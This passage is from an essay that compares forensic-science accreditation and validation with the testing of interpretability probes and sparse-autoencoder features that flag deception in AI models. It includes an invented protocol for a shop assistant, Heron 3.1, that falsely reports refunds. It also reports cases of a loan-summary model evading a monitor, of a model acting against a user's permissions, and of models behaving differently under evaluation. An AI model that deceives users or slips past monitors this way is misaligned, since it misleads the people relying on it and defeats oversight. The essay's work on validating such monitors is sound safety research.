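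England and Wales made forensic quality requirements binding more recently, through the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and a code of practice that took effect in October 2023. For many types of work, the code requires accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 or a related standard. The regulator can investigate a provider whose work may put the course of justice at risk and order it to stop that work until it has fixed the problem.

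Breaking the code is not itself a crime, and courts can still admit the evidence, but they may take the breach into account. This gives defence lawyers a specific document to cite. It also gives somebody the power to act between an accreditor's visits, which might have helped in Colorado, where staff had raised concerns that outsiders did not hear about.

The code has been in force for only about three years, which is too short to judge whether it prevents serious misconduct. The anomalies in Colorado went back fifteen years before anyone uncovered their extent, so a lack of known misconduct in the code's first few years would be weak evidence that the English system works.

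### What would an assessor ask an interpretability team?

An assessor could use the same seven parts of ISO/IEC 17025 to examine the team that reads a model's activations before release.

| Part | Evidence to request | Could a team provide it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Who can change, delay or suppress the team's findings | Partly |
| Competence | Which analyses each person may do alone, and how they qualified | Partly |
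| Equipment | The exact version of the model, probe, SAE and software behind each result | Yes |
| Methods | Validation on the model under examination, completed before use | Partly |
| Uncertainty | Error counts with intervals, and the variation between repeated runs | Partly |
| Records | Every transcript examined, the original readings and a log of changes | Yes |
| Corrective action | Known mistakes and the search for earlier results they affected | Yes |

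Keeping records would be the easiest place to start, although storing every activation is impractical. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer represents each word fragment with 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.3 megabytes per fragment, or 13 gigabytes for a transcript of 10,000 fragments. A team could instead save the text, the exact model weights, the code and the readings it used, so that a reviewer can recompute the rest.

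The reviewer should start from the original data. In Colorado, the analyst's spreadsheet hid information that was in the instrument's data, and an interpretability team could similarly mislead readers by leaving inconvenient transcripts out of its summary. A complete list of the transcripts, made before anyone looks at the readings, would let the reviewer see what was left out.

Interpretability teams could also take corrective action. If a team had used the probe code in which Cooney and colleagues found an apparent mistake, it would need to identify all results that depended on the code, recalculate them and tell the people who had relied on them. Fixing the code only for future use would repeat the bureau's 2018 error.

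Staff competence is harder to establish because interpretability has no recognised qualification. A developer could still require staff to find planted objectives in test models before they sign reports alone, much as forensic scientists need authorisation before doing casework.

Methods and uncertainty estimates depend on unfinished research. A team can measure how well a probe detects lies the model was prompted or trained to tell, and how much a sparse autoencoder (SAE) score varies between runs. It cannot yet measure how often a probe misses deception that develops naturally, because researchers have too few confirmed examples. An assessor should allow the team to report that limitation but reject claims that go beyond it.

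Impartiality depends on the company's structure. ISO/IEC 17025 allows in-house laboratories, so employment by Anthropic would not disqualify a team. An assessor would ask whether the executive who sets the release date can also edit the findings, and whether the team can report serious concerns to someone outside that executive's chain of command. Organisational independence would not be enough, since Washington's laboratory was independent of the police and still allegedly hid information.

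The accreditor would also need a way to hear from outsiders. Prosecutors in Washington could have the cartridge cases re-examined, but an AI company's customers usually cannot inspect the model's weights. The accreditor would therefore have to do some of the re-examination itself, on transcripts it chose and with secure access to the model, rather than assess only the developer's account of its own work.

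The scope of accreditation is a practical problem because new models may require new probes every few months. Accreditors in other fields sometimes grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory add methods of a type it has already shown it can validate. A team could have a scope for "linear probes that detect false denials in text conversations", for example, and publish a validation report for each model. The accreditor would check a sample of those reports.

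Finding assessors may take longer than any of this. ASCLD/LAB drew its inspectors from laboratories that were already accredited. Interpretability has no accredited laboratories, and many people qualified to assess one developer's team either work for another developer or hope to.

### Do the new AI audit rules require any of this?

US lawmakers have started to propose or require outside audits of AI developers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI systems. A certified developer would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. The bill would have required the Attorney General to consider the qualifications of an organisation's staff, but let the organisation propose its own way of assessing risks.

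Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would have made auditors enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report their misconduct. A register helps people find out who did an audit and whether anyone has complained, but enrolment requires much less of an auditor than demonstrating competence at a named test. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028.

In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that appoints a weak auditor risks little beyond its reputation.

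Requiring a developer to hire an auditor doesn't ensure that the auditor is qualified to judge all of the developer's claims. An audit firm might confirm that a developer followed its safety policy even if nobody at the firm could tell whether a probe's cut-off was sound. Readers of the audit could then trust the developer's interpretability claims more than the audit justified. Critics of vacuous forensic standards identified this risk, and publishing the audit's scope would reduce it by showing which claims the auditor had tested.

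Accreditation of AI testing exists in a narrow form. NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program uses ISO/IEC 17025 to accredit laboratories that test biometric systems. One such test checks whether a photograph or mask can fool a face scanner. This is much more like ordinary laboratory testing than examining a model's intentions is, because the tester knows which faces are fake and can count the scanner's mistakes.

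AI companies can also seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems responsibly. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The certificate covers the company's management system, including how it identifies and handles risks. It doesn't show that the company can measure deception in a model's activations. A team would need accreditation for that particular test.

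## What would a written protocol for a deception probe contain?

An accreditor would need a team's written procedure for using a deception probe to check the team's work against it. Nobody has published a standard for such a procedure. The protocol below is an illustration, and its model and numbers are invented.

The most similar published proposal is the "Operational Validity Contract" for probes that monitor AI agents, which Gao (2026) sets out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. The contract's eight fields cover what the probe predicts and when, what counts as one case, which cases must stay out of the test data, how the researcher sets the threshold, what burden alarms impose, and which rival method the probe has to beat and with what information. Gao designed the contract to decide how strong a claim one evaluation supports. A working protocol also has to cover how the team words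 its report and what the team does when the model changes.

Suppose an online shop uses an assistant called Heron 3.1, which can look up orders and refunds. The developer worries that Heron sometimes tells a customer that a refund has been sent when the record it just retrieved shows no refund.

| Field | Weak wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | The probe detects deception. | The probe estimates whether any reply contradicts a record that Heron had already retrieved in the same transcript. |
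| Model and probe version | The team tested the latest Heron. | The team tested Heron 3.1 with probe 7 and has published checksums for the weights, system prompt and probe code. |
| Training data | The team used diverse transcripts. | The team used 4,000 transcripts, half with a contradiction. A published list gives the source of each, the writer of the replies and the person who checked the label. |
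| Where the probe reads | The probe reads the middle layers. | The probe reads layer 40 of 80 and averages over each reply. A transcript's score is its highest reply score. |
| Threshold | The team shall choose a suitable threshold. | The team shall set the threshold so that 1% of 2,000 honest transcripts exceed it, and shall publish it before the test. |
| Test data | The team shall test the probe on new data. | An outside organiser shall supply at least 1,000 honest and 200 deceptive transcripts from Heron 3.1. At least 300 of the honest ones shall concern complaints or refused refunds. |
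| Operational range | The probe is for customer service. | The probe is for English transcripts of 2 to 20 turns that use the lookup tool. For all others, the team shall report "not validated". |
| Wording of the report | The team shall describe its results accurately. | Any statement about flags shall give the validation counts and the expected share of correct flags at three assumed rates of deception. |
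| Revalidation | The team shall revalidate after significant changes. | After any change to the weights, their numerical precision, the system prompt, the tools or the probe code, the team shall report no flags until it has repeated the test. |

### The question, the version and the training data

The question is narrow because the organiser needs to know the right answer for every test transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly trained their probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes are false, and left out misleading truths and deceptive intent. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the conversation clearly shows it, the model says it once researchers remove the pressure to say otherwise, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

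Heron's protocol relies only on the first kind, which anyone can check by reading the transcript. This has two drawbacks. The validation does not cover lies about Heron's own goals, because no shop record could contradict them. A contradiction is also not always a lie, because Heron might have misread the record.

A model's name does not identify it precisely enough. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied 16 updates to public models, and in three, the standing instructions (the system prompt) or the input format changed along with the weights. A protocol would therefore record the system prompt, the input format and a checksum of the weights file, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. It would specify the data just as carefully. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) fixes the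 exact revision of each data set, divides it by a rule that depends only on its content, and uses the same random seed in every run.

A list of training data lets readers see what is missing. Hollinsworth and colleagues disclose that only 5.5% of their transcripts contain written reasoning, that almost all the replies came from models other than those they probed, and that most of the material is artificial. They also estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, assuming another AI model's judgements are correct.

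The same share of wrong labels in a test set could inflate the probe's false alarm count. Of 1,000 transcripts labeled honest, about seven would contain a contradiction. A probe that caught all seven would appear to have raised seven false alarms, when the team is trying to show that it raises about ten in total. People therefore need to check the test labels by hand before they see the probe's scores.

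### The threshold, the test and the range

A small change in the threshold can greatly change how much a probe catches. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. When it allowed them on 1%, the probe caught 18.9%. A team that chose its threshold after seeing such results could pick whichever figure suited its argument.

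The team also has to set the threshold on one group of honest transcripts and measure the false-positive rate on another. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds set for a 10% false-positive rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. Gao uses the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule to find that a team needs at least 59 independent honest cases to set a threshold for a 5% limit with 95% confidence, and at least 299 for a 1% limit. In another test, Gao had only 23 cases, too few even for a 10% limit, and set no threshold rather than report zero false positives from a monitor that could never raise an alarm.

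The protocol counts false alarms per transcript, not per reply, because staff will have to read whole transcripts and false alarms add up over a long one.

The organiser should also run simpler methods on the same transcripts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) criticises work on strategic-deception probes for reporting AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 without comparing them with a word-based classifier or a random direction in the activations. Heron's probe should also be compared with a stronger baseline, an AI model that reads the transcript and checks each reply against the records. Gao points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so an ideal reader who saw all of that input could do at least as well as any probe. A real reader may do worse, and a probe may take less compute. But if the text reader does just as well, the developer cannot claim that examining Heron's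 activations revealed anything extra.

The test set determines the operational range. If the organiser supplied only English transcripts, the team has no error rate for Spanish ones. The complaints and refused refunds serve the same purpose as similar-looking prints from different fingers in a fingerprint study, because the probe may be more likely to give a false positive on an honest refusal than on an honest delivery date.

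### Which of the eight forensic requirements could a team meet?

The table applies the eight validation requirements from *Vacuous standards* to Heron's probe.

| Requirement | What it means here | Who could meet it now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Validate before use | Report no flags until the test is complete | A current team |
| 2. Validate the whole method | Test the probe together with the staff who read flagged transcripts | A current team |
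| 3. Use realistic test data | Include deception that arose without instructions or special training | Nobody yet |
| 4. Run enough trials | Claim no lower error rate than the counts support | A current team, for planted deception |
| 5. Validate each practitioner | Measure how often each reader judges flagged transcripts correctly | A team with outside help |
| 6. Test whether staff can follow the protocol | Have a second analyst rerun the probe from stored files | A current team |
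| 7. Hide the answers and their proportions | Have outsiders prepare the transcripts and keep the labels | A team with outside help |
| 8. Set the pass mark in advance and hide it | Have the organiser decide what error rates are acceptable | A team with outside help |

The third requirement would be difficult even for this narrow question. The shop could probably find real transcripts in which Heron's replies contradict the records, but it could rarely tell whether Heron had misread the record or had represented the truth and stated something else. The deceptive test transcripts therefore have to come from versions of Heron instructed or trained to contradict the records, and this approach has the same limits as planting objectives in an auditing game.

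Requirement eight conflicts slightly with advice from AI evaluators. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that evaluators publicly register their hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules before a run, whereas under the forensic guidance, the practitioner should preferably not know the pass mark. The team could publish the rest of its plan and let the organiser keep the pass mark sealed until the results are in.

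### How many flags would be right?

In this invented example, the organiser uses 1,000 honest and 200 deceptive transcripts. The probe flags 10 of the honest ones, a false-positive rate of 1% (95% interval about 0.5% to 1.8%). It flags 160 of the deceptive ones, a detection rate of 80% (about 74% to 85%). The team then runs the probe on 100,000 real transcripts, of which 1 in 1,000 is deceptive.

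| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 flags are right, or about 7%. The probe rarely makes a mistake on an honest transcript, but there are so many honest transcripts that the false alarms outnumber the correct flags by twelve to one. In general, if *p* is the share of deceptive transcripts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate,

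share of flags that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on *p*, which the team does not know. If 1 transcript in 100 were deceptive, about 45% of flags would be right. If 1 in 10,000 were, fewer than 1% would be. The share also depends on the false-positive rate, which is uncertain. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the share could be as high as 14% if the false-positive rate is 0.5%, the bottom of its interval, or as low as 4% if the rate is 1.8%, the top.

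The team can't work out *p* from the number of flags either. If Heron never deceived anybody, the probe would still produce about 1,000 flags, and the validation results are consistent with anywhere from about 500 to 1,800. A total of 1,079 is therefore compatible with no deception.

The probe could still be useful. Staff who read all 1,079 flagged transcripts would find 80 deceptive ones, whereas the same number chosen at random would contain about one.

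### What may the report say?

On these numbers, the team could write:

> The probe flagged 1,079 of 100,000 transcripts. In validation, it flagged 10 of 1,000 honest transcripts and 160 of 200 in which Heron 3.1 had been made to contradict its records. The rate of such contradictions in ordinary use is unknown. About 1% of flags are correct if the rate is 1 in 10,000 transcripts, 7% if it is 1 in 1,000, and 45% if it is 1 in 100. A flag is a reason to read a transcript but does not show that Heron lied, and an unflagged transcript may still be dishonest.

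After staff have read the flagged transcripts, the team could add how many contained a real contradiction, since it has records to compare them with. A team using a probe for hidden goals would have no such records.

The team should not write that the probe is "99% accurate". The probe does give the right answer on 98,981 of the 100,000 transcripts, but a probe that never flagged anything would be right on 99,900.

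Gao's three levels of claim can guide the rest of the wording. At the lowest level, if the probe ranks new examples well, a team may say that the activations contain information that separates honest from deceptive transcripts. To say that the probe adds something useful, the team must also show that it outperforms a good competing method given the same text at the same moment. To say that the alarm works at a stated false-positive rate, the team needs a threshold it set independently, enough deceptive cases, and evidence that the test conditions match the conditions of use. None of the four settings Gao examined reached the highest level.

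None of the three levels covers a claim that the model "knew" or "intended" something. Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to use probing results to claim that a model uses the information a probe finds, or to judge alignment or safety. They consider early detection, or triage before further analysis, appropriate, and the sample wording stays within those uses. Anthropic's system card states that Mythos 5 was aware its actions were transgressive, a claim that would need evidence beyond a probe's score.

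### When does the team have to test again?

A probe can keep nearly the same AUROC after a model update and still produce far more false positives. Shire and Kim trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts exceeded it, and then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or the threshold. Across 18 combinations of update and data set, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

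AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds two points to every score, the order stays the same, but harmless prompts that used to score just below the threshold now score above it. An update can also lower the scores. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, false alarms almost disappeared, but the probe caught only 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%.

Eight of the ten large increases came from a batch of nine combinations in which most updates turned a raw model into an assistant. That is probably a bigger change than a company would make to a working product. In the other batch, which mostly covered updates to existing assistants, the rate changed by a factor of two or more in three of nine combinations. The batches also used different input formats, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference to the kind of update.

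Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on two models. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after further training, but in only 1% to 3% after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Probes for private information were the most fragile and probes for refusal the least. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between refusal training and quantisation. Duan recommends revalidating probes by default after any further training.

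Heron's protocol also includes quantisation, because a stable AUROC does not guarantee a stable false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tested Duan's AUROC criteria as a warning of shifts in that rate. In a wider comparison across many layers, the criteria caught 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. An estimate from the scores of stored harmless prompts caught 91.8% of them and correctly cleared 89.8% of the other cases. The protocol leaves out hardware changes. When Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of graphics chip, the activations differed slightly but the false-positive rate hardly changed.

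Repairing the threshold can take little work. In all nine combinations in the first batch, Shire and Kim brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts. A deception probe needs more work because it reads the model's replies, and Heron 3.2 would not write the same replies as Heron 3.1. The team would have to collect new honest transcripts, and also new deceptive ones, because the probe could still miss lies after its false-positive rate was corrected.

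### How does this compare with proposed standards for probing?

Barez and colleagues' survey proposes six methodological standards for studies that use probes:

1. Compare the probe with a control task.
2. Use the simplest adequate probe, unless extra complexity is justified.
3. Test whether the model uses the information.
4. Report results across layers as well as the best one.
5. Distinguish information that is present from information that the model uses.
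6. Report how stable the findings are across random seeds and data splits.

In a control task, researchers give the training examples random labels and train the probe again. If it does almost as well, its success comes from its own flexibility. To test whether the model uses the information, they can remove the probe's direction *w* from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes:

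*h̃* = *h* − (*h·w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

A change in behaviour is evidence that the model uses that information, provided the edit did not damage anything else. If behaviour does not change, the model may still be using another copy of the information. Lan and colleagues similarly advise researchers, in their draft guidelines, to follow probing with causal interventions.

Heron's protocol should include the control task and the stability check, which the team could add with little extra work. The preference for simple probes is less important for an alarm. Hollinsworth and colleagues got some of their best results from a complex probe, and errors on new transcripts matter more to the shop than how easily researchers can interpret the probe. The causal test could also be skipped, as long as Heron's team makes no claim about what Heron knew.

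A study could meet all six standards without giving a false-positive rate, an operational range or any rule for what to do after an update, because Barez and colleagues were mainly concerned with what researchers may conclude about a model's representations. The wording would also need to be more precise before anyone could audit it. For example, "unless additional complexity is justified" doesn't specify who decides. Barez and colleagues' more general five-step evaluation protocol does ask researchers to define success criteria at the start, though they admit that many thresholds lack a theoretical basis and will need calibration.

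### What changes for a sparse autoencoder feature?

If the developer instead wants to report that the feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active, most of the fields stay the same, but three need different content.

The version has to identify the dictionary, the complete set of features from one trained SAE, because feature 96697 may represent something unrelated in another SAE, even one trained on the same model. Barez and colleagues recommend training with several random seeds and checking whether similar features appear each time.

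The test data have to show how often the feature misses its concept. Lan and colleagues warn that a feature can fail to activate on examples of its own concept because of absorption, in which a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for guilt might not activate on tax fraud, for instance, if another feature already covers fraud. Someone who reads only the passages on which the feature is most active will never see these misses. The organiser has to collect passages about wrongdoing without using the feature to find them, then count those on which it fails to activate.

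The report also needs a baseline from randomly chosen features. Suppose the feature is active on 60 of 100 passages about guilt and 5 of 100 similar passages that are not about guilt, while randomly chosen features are active on about 4 of 100 in each group. The developer could then cite the feature's activity as some evidence that the text or the model's processing involves guilt, but not its inactivity as evidence that guilt is absent, because the feature missed 40 of the passages about guilt.

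## Where does the comparison fail?

The most serious difference between the two fields is that nobody can build a model whose real intentions are beyond dispute, whereas a firearms researcher who fires two bullets from one gun knows for certain that they share a source. Heron's testers could label every transcript because the shop's records showed whether it had sent a refund, but no such record shows what a model believes or intends.

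### Why is deception so hard to label?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind define strategic deception as trying to make someone believe something false to achieve a result. They give several reasons why researchers have so few confirmed examples of it.

One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. Other cases are harder to judge. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications and earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which the monitor missed. It may have planned this or picked up a habit, and its summaries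 could look the same either way.

Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive. Models have rarely deceived people in their usual role as an assistant, so researchers often put them in fictional situations that encourage deception. The model may treat the fiction as an instruction to play a part. A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be honest.

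Researchers often use a simple rule to decide whether a model lied. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. The rule is easy to apply, but a probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones did not rank actual lies consistently when models wrote their own replies in a game. In a separate check, the probes still told the instructions apart when the researchers inserted replies that gave no answer, so lying could not explain the difference.

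### Does a narrower question solve the problem?

The best reply is to stop asking about intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this by looking only for knowing falsehoods. Von Klinski and colleagues compare a model's answers with its "default belief", which they establish by asking each question five times while the model acts as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. They keep only the questions it answers correctly.

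Both definitions let researchers label examples consistently, but they don't resolve the dispute. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally difficult to say whether a model believes something. If a model answers consistently five times as an assistant, that doesn't prove what it believes while it is playing a medieval physician.

Cooney and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of belief. They surveyed seven families of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then trained their own models and checked whether the hidden belief affected unrelated tasks. One model denied knowing that its user was a woman, but when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form, and cited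 the user's gender as the explanation in its written reasoning.

Showing that a model secretly believes something other than what it says is good evidence of a lie, but Cooney and colleagues point out that this check is circular because it is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test cases only from lies that some method already exposes, which is like testing fingerprint examiners only on marks that another examiner has identified. The circularity also helped the best of their four detectors, an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, partly because they had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

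Doubtful labels also limit what a test can measure. In the popular test set that Cooney and colleagues checked, a second AI model disputed 34% of the answers marked as lies. If that model was right every time, a perfect lie detector would flag only 66% of those answers and look mediocre. A detector that flagged 90% would look much better, but it would be responding to something other than lying.

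How much this matters depends on the claim. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support statements such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". The weak hope doesn't require agreement about beliefs, because an auditor can count how often alarms point to real misbehaviour, even if the detector is responding to misbehaviour in general. The strong hope does require confirmed examples of what models believe.

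### Can a quality system keep up with new models?

Fingerprints keep their pattern for life, so a study of how accurately examiners compare them remains useful for years. AI models can change within months, as when Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. One model update raised a probe's false-positive rate from about 1% to 15%, so an error rate measured on one version may be out of date by the time an accreditor reviews it.

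Digital forensics has long faced this problem. Its examiners recover data from phones and computers, and manufacturers keep changing how those devices store it. A program that recovers deleted messages from this year's phones may miss them on next year's.

NIST's Computer Forensics Tool Testing programme has tested such programs for more than twenty years. It works in four steps:

1. NIST staff and law enforcement experts choose a type of tool and write a specification of what it should do.
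2. They turn each requirement into statements that a test can check, and invite public comment.
3. NIST prepares data with known contents, runs the tool and compares the result with the right answer.
4. The tool's maker reviews the report before the Department of Homeland Security publishes it.

Disk-imaging tools copy a suspect's drive so that examiners can work without altering the original. NIST can test such a tool by filling a drive with known data, copying it and checking whether every readable part of the copy matches the original. Testers can also put ten messages on a phone, delete four and count how many of those four a recovery tool finds. In both tests, the testers know the correct answer for certain, as firearms researchers do, and they can repeat the test for every new version of a tool.

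But the programme has trouble keeping up. *Evaluating Malware Forensics Tools* (Kennedy, Bandara and Price, 2022) cites other researchers who say that its reports cover older versions of current tools, concentrate on copying data, and test a "tiny subset" of the functions that need testing. NIST has since offered laboratories free test software for some types of tool, so that they can test new versions themselves and share the results. This would probably work better for interpretability too, because no central body could test every probe on every model.

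Two other American testers, the Department of Defense's Cyber Crime Center and a working group of digital examiners, share their results only with US law enforcement. Kennedy and colleagues note that outsiders therefore cannot reproduce the tests. If an AI developer validated a probe but kept the report private, outsiders could not reproduce that validation either.

### Does ISO/IEC 17025 suit digital work?

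The Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales based its codes of practice on ISO/IEC 17025 and expected digital laboratories to show that their methods were "fit for purpose". Kennedy and colleagues complain that the codes did not define the phrase, specify which measurements to use or set a threshold.

Marshall and Paige argued in 2018 that the codes focused on what the customer wanted and lacked technical requirements. A detective, for instance, may ask for all the messages on a phone but will not know how a tool should treat a database the phone has partly overwritten. Tully and colleagues took the opposite view in 2020, arguing that practitioners themselves had to clearly specify the requirements for their tools and methods.

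Tully and colleagues are right that practitioners are better placed than detectives to write technical requirements. But a laboratory that writes its own requirements can write easy ones, as the DNA software standard allowed. Many laboratories also use the same commercial tools, so they would repeat each other's work. NIST's approach addresses these problems well because its specification gives laboratories common requirements, while ISO/IEC 17025 covers their staff, records and checks.

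A specification has to define what a tool can reasonably do. One comparison of leading programs concluded that all four had failed to combat data wiping. Kennedy and colleagues object that a tool hasn't failed if the data no longer exist. An interpretability specification would need a similar provision, because a probe cannot find a belief that the model does not represent.

Digital forensics is the closer precedent for managing change, and interpretability teams could adopt its shared specifications, reusable test data and separate results for each version. It is less helpful for deciding what a result means. Whether a deleted message was on a phone has a definite answer, but researchers can agree on every number in a model's activations and still disagree about whether the model was lying.

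### What if the model reacts to the test?

Training can alter how a model represents whatever an interpretability tool looks for, whereas fingerprints don't change in response to how examiners study them. Cooney and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

Digital examiners have faced a milder version of this problem. To study malicious software safely, they run it on a virtual machine, a computer simulated inside another computer. Some malware used to quit or behave differently when it detected one. Kennedy and colleagues cite researchers who argue that this is now less common because virtual machines have become so widespread that they are worth attacking too. If so, malware changed its behaviour less once the test environment looked like an ordinary target. Realistic tests should also help with models that behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, but they can't guarantee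 that a model will behave the same way in real use.

### A bullet has one gun, but behaviour can have several causes

A fingerprint examiner usually chooses between the explanation that the same finger left both prints and the explanation that different fingers did. A likelihood ratio needs two such explanations, but there is no fixed list of alternative explanations to compare with an SAE feature's label.

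The invented guilt feature described earlier was active on 60 of 100 passages about guilt and 5 of 100 similar passages about other things, so its activity is 60/5 = 12 times as probable if the passage is about guilt. Suppose it is also active on 50 of 100 passages that mention dishonesty but in which nobody feels guilty. Compared with those passages, the ratio is only 60/50 = 1.2, so the activity is very weak evidence that a passage concerns guilt rather than just dishonesty. A team that didn't think of dishonesty as an alternative explanation would still report a ratio of 12.

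Neuroscientists call a similar mistake reverse inference. A brain region that is active when people are afraid may also be active in other states, so its activity does not show that somebody is afraid.

Claims about causes raise another difficulty. Only one gun fired a given bullet, but a neural network can contain several mechanisms that would each produce the same behaviour. If researchers disable one, others may take over.

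*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists four ways for an explanation to go wrong:

- The result varies with the data or the random seed.
- Even the best available explanation fits the network poorly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The researchers measured something other than what they claim.

Standard statistics can deal with variation between runs, but the paper treats it as a deeper problem when several explanations fit equally well. More data of the same kind won't settle which is right.

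Forensic scientists also ask about causes. A DNA expert may have to consider whether a suspect held a knife during an attack or had borrowed it the week before. Bloodstain analysts ask about causes too, but their field is a poor model to copy. The 2009 committee considered its uncertainties enormous, and critics called its standards vacuous.

The *Dead Salmons* paper has a better reply, which is to judge an explanation by its predictions. Researchers would state in advance what questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will score wrong answers. To test the claim that Mythos Preview represented emptying some files as wrong, a team could predict that the feature would be much less active if the user had explicitly allowed the model to empty them. The team could also predict that the feature would stay active if the model did something else forbidden without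 using words such as "dishonest". If either prediction failed, the team would have to change the claim.

Success would support the claim that the feature tracks whether the user has allowed an action, but it would still not justify calling the feature "guilt". An executive deciding whether to release the model could act on that claim without settling whether a model can feel shame.

### Who can challenge a safety claim?

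In a criminal trial, a judge can exclude forensic evidence and the defendant can dispute it. Federal judges have rejected DNA results from samples outside a laboratory's validated range. When a developer writes in a system card that a model is unlikely to cause harm, no judge has to approve the method behind the claim, and readers have no right to question the people who used it.

Courts protect defendants less than this contrast suggests. Most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, so nobody tests the evidence at trial. Judges also accepted bite-mark evidence for decades. Companies may refuse to reveal how their software works. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a sentencing judge to consider a risk score from a commercial program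 called COMPAS. The court acknowledged concerns about transparency and warned that such a score could not be the only basis for a decision.

A defendant has a strong motive to find mistakes in forensic evidence and a legal opportunity to look for them, but there may be no one with both when a developer makes a safety claim. The audit laws that some US states have proposed or passed could give auditors that role, but only if they can examine the evidence and have good reason to look for faults.

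### What happened to Rule 707?

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to meet reliability standards based on *Daubert*. But it is unclear whether the rule applies when a party presents a program's output without an expert, perhaps through a witness who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. In May 2025, the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 to publish a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to such output. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department cast the only vote against publication and that public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

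The department then sent a 13-page letter predicting "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. A trial lawyers' association worried the rule would make it harder to use familiar evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

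*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a revised draft from May that replaces the broad term "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The committee did not recommend adopting the draft and decided to consult technical experts first.

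Those experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. They struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI rules, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years, or until mid-2029 at the earliest.

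The rule would cover evidence at trial, so it would not make developers defend their system cards to the public. Its draft explanatory note is still useful because it lists what a judge should consider:

- whether the training data suit the people or situation in the case
- whether someone has validated the process in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps or deletes, and whether others can reproduce the output
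- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why the process works

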